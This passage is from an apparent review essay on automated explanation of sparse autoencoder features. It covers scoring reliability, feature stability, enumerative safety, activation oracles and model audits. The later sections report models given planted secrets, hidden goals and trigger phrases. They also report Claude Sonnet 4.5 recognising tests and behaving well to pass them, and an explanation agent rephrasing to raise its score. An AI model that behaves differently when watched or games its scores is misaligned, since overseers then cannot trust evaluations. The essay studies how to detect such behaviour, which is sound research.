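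With a sample of 50, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to a half. The rate also depends on the standard. Someone who wanted only a true statement about a feature's inputs would reject the two wrong explanations and perhaps the seven that were too broad or too narrow, at most 18% of the sample.

Output-centric failures are the hardest to find from the scores because detection and fuzzing ignore a feature's effect on the output. For the feature about applications, Delphi's description of the inputs scored 85.5% on detection, while a human expert's description of the output scored 55%.

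Guo and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect such gaps. They prove that a model's activations and outputs on ordinary prompts don't, in general, determine what happens when someone edits its internal state. Two models could behave identically on all those prompts but respond differently to an edit that pushes the state in a direction it never takes without editing. Their theorem is about choosing features to edit, but an explanation based on the texts that activate a feature relies on the same kind of evidence.

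Parkhamchuk and Payne's criticism that automated methods explain output-centric features wrongly is fair for catalogues that describe only inputs. They apply it to all current automated methods, which is too strong, because DAFI produces a separate description of each feature's output.

### An agent and human experts on the same features

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to fix these failures. It could look at weak activations as well as strong ones, see which tokens a feature promotes, change the feature's activation while the model was generating text, and check its hypotheses on new sentences. For a feature about recorded evidence, for instance, it wrote sentences about music videos to test whether the word "video" was enough to activate the feature. It could also score a draft explanation and revise it.

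For comparison, interpretability experts explained features using similar tools on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The table gives average scores for the 27 features with explanations from all three methods.

| Source of the explanations | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Best score on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 features |
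| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 features |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 feature |

Parkhamchuk and Payne's summary compares the experts' detection score of 58% with the other two methods' overall averages, which makes the gap look larger than it is. On overall average, the experts scored 16 points lower than Delphi.

The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, so running it on a dictionary of 262,144 features would cost about $102,000 to $446,000. Writing and testing explanations for the same dictionary with an open model would cost about $3,400 at the prices Paulo and colleagues give. The agent was at least 30 times as expensive and scored slightly lower.

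The agent caused some of this itself. On long runs it lost track of early findings, and several times it reached a correct explanation and then replaced it with a worse one. It once rephrased an explanation 45 times trying for a 2% gain. It rarely used the tool for changing activations, because the results did not improve its score.

As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its explanations came to resemble Delphi's. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one did better than both the agent and Delphi. This suggests that any system that selects explanations by score, including the one Choi and colleagues built, may find wording that raises the score without adding information about the feature.

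### Two readings of the experts' low scores

The experts may have explained the features worse. An explanation should allow somebody else to predict when a feature will be active. The experts described feature 7 as responding to grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, and this description scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing, well below chance. Parkhamchuk and Payne say the description was accurate when they tested it by hand. But an explanation that only its writers can apply is of little use in a catalogue.

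Alternatively, the scorer may handle careful explanations badly. Delphi's explanation of feature 1, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The experts wrote that the feature activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date", and their explanation scored 59%.

The experts are probably not to blame for that result. Any text that contains "so far" fits both explanations, and few random inactive texts would contain any of the other phrases in the longer one, so a careful reader should do about as well with the longer explanation, or better. The scorer probably misapplied the longer explanation, perhaps because it lists single words before the phrases they belong to.

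The embedding scores, which don't require a language model to apply the explanation as a rule, also support this reading. The experts were only 1.6 points behind on this measure, so they seem to have identified roughly the right subject matter. This support is modest because embedding scores agree only weakly with human ratings.

Human authorship can't fully explain the low scores of Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts, since the people who explained 100 features for Paulo and colleagues scored as well as Llama 70B on detection and fuzzing. The experts were trying to cover edge cases, weak activations and effects on the output, which probably lowered their scores. In 2024, when one of its researchers explained 35 features by hand for comparison with the first version of the pipeline, EleutherAI had already warned that people don't always write with high detection and fuzzing scores in mind, and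 that the explanations people find good might need different measures.

Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that the features themselves limit the scores. The best of the three methods averaged 91.6% on features with at least half their activation on a single token, but 76.7% on the features spread over the most tokens. This is consistent with some features having no short, accurate explanation, although each group had only five features. The experts' low scores add little to the argument, because they don't show that the other two methods had reached a limit.

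### Telling a feature from its neighbours

An explanation in a catalogue should distinguish its feature from similar ones. EleutherAI tested this in 2024 with a harder version of the detection test. It replaced the random inactive texts with the strongest examples of the ten features whose directions were most similar. Accuracy fell from above 80% to roughly chance, and recovered as the comparison features became less similar.

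The result somewhat overstates the problem, because similar features are often active on the same text and EleutherAI did not remove these overlaps. If two features respond to base64 strings, a scorer may correctly predict that a string activates the first feature, yet the test counts the answer as wrong. The explainer also never received the neighbours' texts, so it had no basis for writing an explanation that excluded them.

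Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found the same difficulty without using a language model as the scorer. They studied 32 public dictionaries, one for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 features each. OpenAI's o4-mini generated the feature descriptions. Five features in layer 18 had descriptions about coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee".

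For each of the five features, the researchers wrote ten words or phrases that fit its description especially well, such as "Urban roast bar" for the café feature. They then measured how strongly all five features responded to each list, after rescaling the activations to make them comparable. Only two of the five lists activated their intended feature most strongly. The list for the wine and coffee feature activated three of the other features more strongly than the wine and coffee feature itself. Someone who wanted to suppress talk of wine and coffee could easily choose the wrong feature by relying on the descriptions.

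Other descriptions were wrong about the feature itself. A feature in layer 29 described as "references to coffee" responded to the token "coff", so it was also active on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and asked the model to continue a sentence about a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". A "Morocco" feature was active on "morsel" and "morals", and one described as being about exposure to hazards or influential experiences was active on camera exposure settings. A feature described as references to climate change was active on almost 97% of all tokens.

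Ronge and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate possible failures, so the examples don't show how common such failures are. They also found descriptions that held up well, including one for another coffee feature, which was active in English, German and Japanese and made the model write about coffee when they increased it. Ordinary detection would probably miss the "coffin" error, since few random texts mention coffins. But a program could find it without a human check by running every token in the vocabulary through the model, as DAFI does.

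### Similar scores for networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether features score badly when they come from a network with random weights, which has learned no concepts. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models, on the same models before any training, and on versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of a similar size. One of these versions kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the network's input.

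A control fed the trained model fresh random numbers for every token, so a word never had the same representation twice. Llama 3.1 70B then explained and scored 100 features from each SAE. Fuzzing scores in the control were close to chance. Scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model but differed more clearly in small models. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that automatic scores distinguished trained from random one-layer networks.

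The explanations of a random network's features may well be true. The network turns the word "coffee" into the same numbers each time, at least before it mixes in information from other words, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to "coffee" and an explainer can describe it correctly. Heap and colleagues acknowledge this, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models. Their result casts doubt on treating a high average score as evidence that the features reveal what a model has learned.

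Heap and colleagues also tried a measure of whether a feature goes beyond single words. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token *t* in its strongest examples, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers contain more abstract features, but stayed low in the random ones. The control had high entropy throughout, so a high value doesn't show that a feature is abstract. Still, entropy and the fuzzing score together separated models that the fuzzing score alone could not, and calculating entropy required no human reviewer.

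### Comparing features with labels that people have already made

Another option is to use human judgements that already exist. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared features from two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, with attributes that people had marked in photographs, such as a bird's striped belly. Their method needs no written explanation. It measures how well a feature's activity matches a label with the F₁ score:

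$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

*TP* is the number of images that have the attribute and activate the feature, *FP* the number that only activate the feature, and *FN* the number that only have the attribute. Suppose 100 images show a striped belly, and a feature is active on 60 of them and on 20 images without one. The feature's score is 120/180, or 0.67.

To allow for feature splitting, the method then looks for a second feature that best covers the 40 images the first one missed. If the second feature covers 30 of those and adds five wrong images, the pair scores 180/215, or 0.84. The search stops when adding another feature no longer raises the score. Larger dictionaries have more candidates and so match better by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

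A match could still be a coincidence. For example, a feature matched to "striped" might respond to a background that often appears behind striped birds. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute. When a bird's solid belly becomes striped, at least one of the features matched to "striped" should switch on, and those matched to "solid" should switch off.

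Only these two measures, of those tested, reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. (Heap and colleagues instead used trained SAEs throughout and varied the network beneath them.) Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to the changed images. Medium-sized ones gave the best balance.

This gives researchers an external standard without a new round of human review, but only for attributes that somebody has already labelled. A feature that represents any other attribute goes unmatched, even if its meaning is clear. The method also depends on changing one attribute of an image at a time, which researchers can't do for a feature whose meaning they don't yet know.

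### Scores that change when the test is repeated

A score that changes each time someone repeats the test is of little use, even if it measures the right thing. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much the scores depend on arbitrary choices. They aimed for about 250 active features per experiment from SAEs for two open language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus 8B. They varied the text collection, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer, and the wording of the explanation, one at a time. Google's Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

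Their main measure is the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The first variance measures real differences between features, and the second measures how much one feature's score changes with the conditions. The ICC is the first variance divided by the sum of the two, so variances of 0.01 and 0.03 give an ICC of 0.25. The researchers treat values below 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good. Each cell below gives the result for Pythia first and then for Apertus.

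| What changed | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text collection | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.03, 0.16 |
| Random draw of examples | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.02, −0.05 |
| Explainer | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.57, 0.44 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.86, 0.93 |

The second row shows the most serious problem for anyone who plans to sort features by score, because the examples are drawn at random. For detection and simulation, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as two randomly chosen sets would. The low end of the list, where supporters of automation expect to find the bad explanations, is probably just as unstable.

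Averages over many features were steadier. Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. But pipeline choices still accounted for more of the variation in scores than SAE design did, for every score and both models. In Pythia's simulation scores, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and SAE design for less than 7%. The largest share for SAE design was 11%, in Apertus's detection scores, where the text collection accounted for 50%. When two SAE designs are scored in different papers, the difference in their scores may therefore come from the pipelines.

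A feature can score differently on Wikipedia and on computer code because it really behaves differently on each, but van der Ben and colleagues also found poor agreement between two general collections of web text. They tested one layer of each model and describe their variance estimates as approximate.

The fuzzing results also appear to conflict with those of Paulo and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.69 between fuzzing scores and human ratings. In standard test theory, a measure's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability, so a reliability of 0.35 would limit this correlation to about 0.59. Fuzzing was probably more reliable in their set-up, perhaps because they used 200 texts per feature.

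Repetition would help with chance variation. If one draw has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* draws has a reliability of

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

For detection on Pythia, averaging five draws would raise the reliability from 0.18 to about 0.52, and averaging 20 would raise it to about 0.81. Explaining and testing a dictionary of 16,384 features 20 times would cost about 4,200 dollars at the prices above, which is still cheap compared with human review. Averaging can't fix the simulation scores, whose reliability across draws was essentially zero, and it doesn't remove errors that recur on every draw.

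### Using people to find out why explanations fail

A low score could mean that the SAE has produced an incoherent feature or that the explainer has missed a clear pattern. A better prompt could help only in the second case. In DECODE, Kim and colleagues tell the two cases apart by having people label a sample of features and using a classifier to extend those labels to the rest.

DECODE collects explanations of each feature from three language models, along with detection, fuzzing and embedding scores for each explanation. It treats agreement between the explainers as a sign of reliability. To measure it, the system splits the explanations into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. For a group $C_k$ and a whole feature, the agreement scores are

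$$S_k = \frac{|E_k| - 1}{N - 1} \sum_{(e,j) \in C_k} w_{e,j}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{N} \sum_k S_k$$

where *N* is the number of explainers, $|E_k|$ is how many of them contributed to the group, and $w_{e,j}$ is the weight of phrase *j* from explainer *e* (one divided by the number of phrases that explainer wrote). Suppose that two of the three explainers write only "words about absence" and the third writes something unrelated. The shared group scores ½ × 2 = 1, the other group scores 0, and the feature's agreement is ⅓. If all three agree, it is 1.

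When comparing pairs of similar features, one expert found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another that was active only on "state". The first seemed to cover every such word except "state", an arbitrary division. Both features' explanations were faithful, so a reviewer who saw either one alone would have approved it. When a feature's explanations don't fit, reviewers record whether the explainers missed a pattern in spelling, missed a pattern in context, or had only noise to work with.

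The three experts who used DECODE on a dictionary of 16,384 features each labelled between 138 and 168 items by hand in about two hours. In all three sets of results, about half the features were well explained, and between 43% and 46% were noisy. So most of the failures came from the SAE, as Parkhamchuk and Payne suspected. At the $70 an hour Kim and colleagues paid, the three-hour sessions cost $630 in total.

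To check the labels, one of the researchers judged 233 features with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Kim and colleagues compared the results using macro-F1, the F₁ score averaged over the five possible diagnoses. The individual experts reached 0.37 to 0.41, hardly better than the 0.36 reached by a rule that used only automatic scores and similarity between features.

Their errors were very different, though. The rule recognised only 10% of the noisy features and labelled 58% of them well explained, while the experts recognised 67–87%. This is the most direct evidence here that people can find failures the scores miss. But the rule accepted explanations with an average score as low as 0.35, although guessing gives 0.5, so a stricter cut-off might have caught more. The reference labels also reflect one researcher's interpretation.

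The three experts together reached 0.62, but at least one of them had labelled every feature in the reference set by hand. The labels the classifier filled in scored only 0.23–0.29. The reference set contains many borderline cases, so the classifier may do better elsewhere. Even so, over 16,000 features had only the classifier's label, which makes DECODE more useful for finding the main source of failure than for deciding whether to trust a particular explanation.

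A human check is also less independent if people see the machine's answer first. One expert read the phrases that the explainers agreed on before looking at the examples, and later had to reverse three judgements. The other two experts formed their own ideas first and did not have this problem. Agreement between explainers is weak evidence when they share a blind spot, and an untrustworthy explainer could mislabel features in ways that another language model would not detect.

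### What would settle the matter

The supporters' claim should be tested directly by measuring how many bad explanations get high scores. Researchers could draw several hundred features at random and have two people judge each explanation without seeing its score. Parkhamchuk and Payne's sample of 50 features is too small. It included 19 failures, so an estimate of the share of bad explanations that get high scores could be off by more than 20 percentage points. A sample of 300 with a similar failure rate would reduce that margin to about nine points.

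To find out why the experts scored badly, people would have to do the detection task in place of the scorer. They would use the experts' explanation of one feature and Delphi's explanation of another, without knowing who wrote which. If they also made worse predictions from the experts' explanations, then the experts did explain the features worse, but if they made better ones, the scorer is the problem. The texts should include weak activations and examples from neighbouring features, and for output-centric features people should predict what changes when someone increases the feature.

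Testing two explanations for each of 300 features, with 20 texts per explanation, would take 12,000 human answers. At the 16 cents per usable answer that Zimmermann and colleagues paid, this would cost about 1,900 dollars, or perhaps twice that because reading takes longer than comparing pictures. If few high-scoring explanations were wrong, people would only need to check an occasional random sample. If many were wrong, someone would have to examine an explanation each time a decision depended on it.

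## Whether every feature has to be explained

The case for explaining every feature comes from AI safety. Suppose a company wants to claim that its model has no mechanism for deceiving users. A single example would disprove the claim, so proving it requires checking everything in the model that could be part of such a mechanism. The hope of doing this by reviewing a full list of the model's features is called enumerative safety. A full review could also uncover dangers nobody had thought of, because the reviewers wouldn't need to know in advance what they were looking for.

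A useful claim would be, for example, that no deception feature influences what a model tells its users about its own work. Claiming that the model has no deception features would go too far, because a model has to represent deception to follow the plot of a thriller. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet do contain features related to lying and power-seeking. To support the narrower claim, reviewers would have to know what each feature does as well as what it responds to.

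### What a clean sample rules out

A random sample is much cheaper than a full review. If a share *p* of the features is harmful, the chance that *n* randomly chosen features are all harmless is about $(1-p)^n$. The largest share that a clean sample leaves open, at 95% confidence, is therefore the solution of

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 features, *p* is about 1%. In a dictionary of 262,144 features, that leaves room for some 2,600 harmful ones.

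Finding a rare harmful feature by random review is also slow. If *K* of the dictionary's *N* features are harmful, a reviewer who checks features in random order reaches the first harmful one after $(N+1)/(K+1)$ inspections on average. The table applies this formula to a dictionary of 262,144 features.

| Harmful features | Average inspections to reach the first | Inspections for a 95% chance of reaching at least one |
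| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 260 | 780 |
| 100 | 2,600 | 7,700 |
| 10 | 23,800 | 67,900 |
| 1 | 131,000 | 249,000 |

With ten harmful features, the average of 23,800 inspections would take one person about 2,000 hours at five minutes each, or more than a working year. With only one harmful feature, a reviewer who wanted to be 95% sure of reaching it would have to inspect 95% of the dictionary. Random sampling detects common problems well, but it provides very little evidence about a danger that could lie in a handful of features.

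These figures assume that reviewers recognise every harmful feature they see, which is optimistic because explanations can be unreliable. If reviewers had a 90% chance of recognising each harmful feature, independently of the others, they would still miss at least one of ten 65% of the time, even after reviewing the entire dictionary.

### What a dictionary leaves out

A perfect review would still cover only the features in the dictionary. Even very large dictionaries lack features for some rare concepts, and the SAEs that Bussmann and colleagues compared failed to reconstruct more than a quarter of the variation in the model's state. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes the approximation error of such dictionaries as significant, with no sign of going away.

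If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct a quarter of the variation in a model's activations, the unexplained share of the model's behaviour may not be a quarter, because some of the missing variation may be noise with little effect on the output. But nobody knows how to tell from the size of the error what is missing, a problem that Google DeepMind raises about its own work on SAEs. The missing part could contain a harmful mechanism, so reviewers can't rule one out by finding nothing harmful among the catalogued features.

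### Whether a second dictionary would match the first

A catalogue of features would also be more convincing if another training run produced the same one. SAE training starts from random weights, and *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that differed only in those weights. When SAEs with about 131,000 features each were trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, they shared only 30% of their features.

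Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual features recur. They trained 96 dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 and calculated, for each feature *i* in one dictionary, the share of the other *N* = 95 that contained a close match:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j^{(k)}\big) \geq 0.7\Big]$$

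Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction, and the bracketed term is 1 if any feature in dictionary *k* has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with $\mathbf{d}_i$. A feature with a match in 57 of the 95 dictionaries scores 0.6. The average score was about 0.75, but few features scored close to that, because many recurred in nearly every run and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

Two more studies show how much the answer depends on the training settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) changed the number of features allowed to be active on each token. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) changed the amount of training data in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*.

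| Source | What the researchers compared | Features that recurred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paulo and Belrose | Different random starts, Llama 3 8B | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 96 random starts, GPT-2 | 75% on average |
| Lim and colleagues | Three random starts, Pythia-70M, 64 active features | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | The same with 128 active features | 56% |
| Lim and colleagues | The same with 256 active features | 3% |
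| Ghosh and colleagues | 50 million and 500 million training tokens, Gemma 2 2B (BatchTopK) | 29% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. Paulo and Belrose studied a dictionary eight times as large as the GPT-2 ones, and Lim and colleagues counted a feature only if it had a match in both of the other runs. Their 3% comes from an unusually poor dictionary, in which only about a fifth of the features were active at least 100 times in 1.3 million tokens, and even among those only 16% recurred.

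The result from Ghosh and colleagues raises a problem for judging a dictionary by its reconstruction. Their SAEs trained on a tenth of the data or less preserved the model's predictions about as well as the SAE trained on all of it, yet most of their features had no strict match in the full-data SAE. In one pair matched with moderate similarity, one feature's explanation was about medical topics such as cancer, and the other's was about mathematical expressions and code.

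Defenders of a catalogue can reply that the unstable features matter least. Gerasimov and colleagues compared switching off stable features with switching off four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Losing the stable features did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The unstable features also lay in much the same region of the model's internal space in every run, even though the individual features differed. A laboratory might therefore review one dictionary and expect most of what matters to carry over to dictionaries from other runs.

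Lim and colleagues estimated from a single run which features would recur, using six simple statistics such as how often a feature is active. For a random pair of one stable and one unstable feature, their classifier ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction lies to its ten nearest neighbours. Features in crowded regions recurred more often, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

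This reply is weaker for the dangers that motivate a full review. The unstable features in GPT-2 were active less often, and their explanations tended to describe surface patterns such as particular word fragments. A feature for a secret trigger phrase would probably fit that description. Gerasimov and colleagues measured impact on ordinary text, where such a feature's effect would also look negligible. If the feature appeared in only 5% of training runs, a laboratory would need 59 dictionaries for a 95% chance that at least one contained it, and someone would still have to recognise it.

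Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break down a model's state, but not a complete list of the features the model uses. If they are right, explaining every feature in one dictionary would not be enough for enumerative safety, because the model may use features that the dictionary leaves out.

### Starting from a question instead

The DeepMind team goes further, arguing that most research shouldn't aim for a complete account of a network. It believes that near-complete reverse-engineering is still far from achievable, while partial understanding has already produced useful results. It recommends choosing a concrete problem, finding a "proxy task" that measures progress on it, and trying the simplest methods first. A proxy task might be to discover a goal that another team has secretly trained into a model.

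The team applies this standard to its own research. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs, mostly measuring how well they reconstructed a model's state with a given number of active features, and says it learned far more once it tried them on tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on a few SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. Attempts to remove knowledge from a model with SAEs also went poorly.

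SAEs helped researchers discover things they weren't looking for, such as features that track whether a model knows about a person or place. The team concludes that SAEs are good for open-ended discovery, but a researcher with a clear target should build a dataset for it instead.

One reader, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, objected that scientists rarely know in advance what a breakthrough will be good for, so demanding early practical results may discourage the most important work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also criticises judging interpretability by a chosen downstream metric. DeepMind's team accepts that a proxy task can mislead. For example, a lie detector could score well on a test by catching only explicit admissions of lying, but miss more careful deception. The team also says it can't rule out that the more ambitious approach would work with enough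 time, so the disagreement is mostly about where additional research effort should go.

### Asking about an activation directly

A more radical way to avoid cataloguing features is to train a language model to answer questions about another model's internal state. Pan and colleagues introduced this task, called LatentQA, in 2024, and Karvonen, Chua and colleagues developed it into a general-purpose tool in *Activation Oracles* (2025). An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with extra training. It receives a question in ordinary language and activations from the original model. Activations here are the full list of numbers the model holds for a token.

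The question contains a placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds the activation $\mathbf{v}_i$ to the oracle's own state $\mathbf{h}_i$ at that placeholder:

$$\mathbf{h}'_i = \mathbf{h}_i + \|\mathbf{h}_i\| \frac{\mathbf{v}_i}{\|\mathbf{v}_i\|}$$

The fraction keeps only the direction of $\mathbf{v}_i$, and the factor in front gives it the same length as $\mathbf{h}_i$. If the oracle's state has length 10 and the activation has length 200, the program adds a vector of length 10.

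Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about the instructions the model had received, such as what tone to adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words before or after those the activations came from. Researchers can produce this last kind from any text without writing questions or answers. Training took 10 GPU hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for one with 70 billion.

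The main tests used models with planted secrets. In one, the model's output hints at a secret word but never includes it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another, the model follows a hidden instruction, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best alternative on three of four such tasks, although they had never been trained on activations from a model with a planted secret.

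An accuracy of 21% also means most answers were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues say the oracle often guesses because it was not trained to express uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports answers that were too vague to test, and confident but made-up ones when the researchers pushed for detail.

It also describes a problem called text inversion. An oracle may infer the nearby text from an activation and then answer using only that text, as any reader could. A correct answer obtained this way is not evidence about the model's internal reasoning.

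Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix these problems. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and ask a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle received only the activations from the first part. With this and other changes, its average score on their tests rose from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance.

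Repeated sampling can also show which answers to trust. On the secret-word task, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues asked ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. They say the improved oracles still hallucinate frequently, and that reading the model's written reasoning is often as informative as asking an oracle.

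Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for a question. Their system has one language model that describes an activation **h** in a short text *z*, and another that rebuilds the activation from the text alone. Training minimises the average error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\|\mathbf{h} - \text{AR}(z)\|^2\big]$$

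where AR is the model that does the rebuilding. This works like an SAE with a paragraph in place of a list of features. The descriptions capture 60–80% of the variation, so they too leave a good deal out.

The loss does not reward true statements, and the descriptions sometimes contain false ones. For example, when a text is about a historical dynasty, a description may wrongly claim that the text mentions a particular king. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is usually right, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

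An oracle gives a reviewer a few answers about one activation in place of millions of feature explanations, but it doesn't show how the model reached its output. A reviewer who doubts a feature's explanation can look at the feature's examples or switch the feature off, but has to find independent evidence to check an oracle's answer.

### What audits have found

Marks and colleagues ran an audit in 2025 that tests whether a search can work without a full catalogue of features. They trained a hidden goal into a model, and researchers who didn't know the goal tried to find it. Google DeepMind lists extracting a hidden goal among the successes of SAEs. The search for a hidden goal can start from the model's odd responses and look only at the features active on them.

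Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the same model to automated auditing agents. Agents that could read the activation descriptions found the cause of the misbehaviour more effectively than agents with other tools, and some succeeded without access to the data that caused it.

Games of this kind are easier than a real audit in one way, because everyone knows there is something to find. Audits of commercial models before release are better evidence. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with this awareness. When they subtracted it from the model's state, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this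 simple method, which required no catalogue of features.

In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The activation descriptions suggested that the model had become convinced that the user's first language wasn't English. The descriptions led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data in which somebody had translated the prompts but not the responses into English.

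The descriptions also indicated that Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Nobody can check such a belief directly, but these indications were more common in test transcripts than in real use, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

### Questions nobody thought to ask

Supporters of full coverage can reply that a targeted search finds only what someone thought to look for. Anthropic had reason to examine test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 because a misalignment rate of 0% was suspicious. If the rate had fallen only slightly, the researchers might have taken the drop for progress. The language switching in Opus 4.6 was also visible to anyone who read the responses. Neither case shows that a targeted search would find a problem with no symptoms.

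Open-ended methods partly answer this objection. In one test, Karvonen and colleagues gave an oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after extra training and asked it only to describe what was happening in the text. An auditing agent that read its answers could typically identify the subject of the training, such as risky financial advice. But the test required a copy of the model from before the extra training, which an auditor may not have. An activation description doesn't need even a general question, so it can suggest a cause nobody had considered.

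These methods still need a prompt on which the problem is active, such as one that contains a secret trigger phrase. A dictionary has a similar weakness, since an SAE is unlikely to learn a feature for a phrase that never occurs in its training text. The dictionary's advantage is that SAEs are commonly trained on hundreds of millions of tokens, far more than auditors could study one activation at a time. An SAE can learn a feature for a rare pattern in that text, which an auditor may notice later.

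A dictionary of features is more useful for raising questions about a network than for proving it safe. Machine-written explanations are cheap enough to produce for a whole dictionary, and a language model could then pick out suspicious features for people to test with experiments. This could reveal a danger that nobody had thought to look for.
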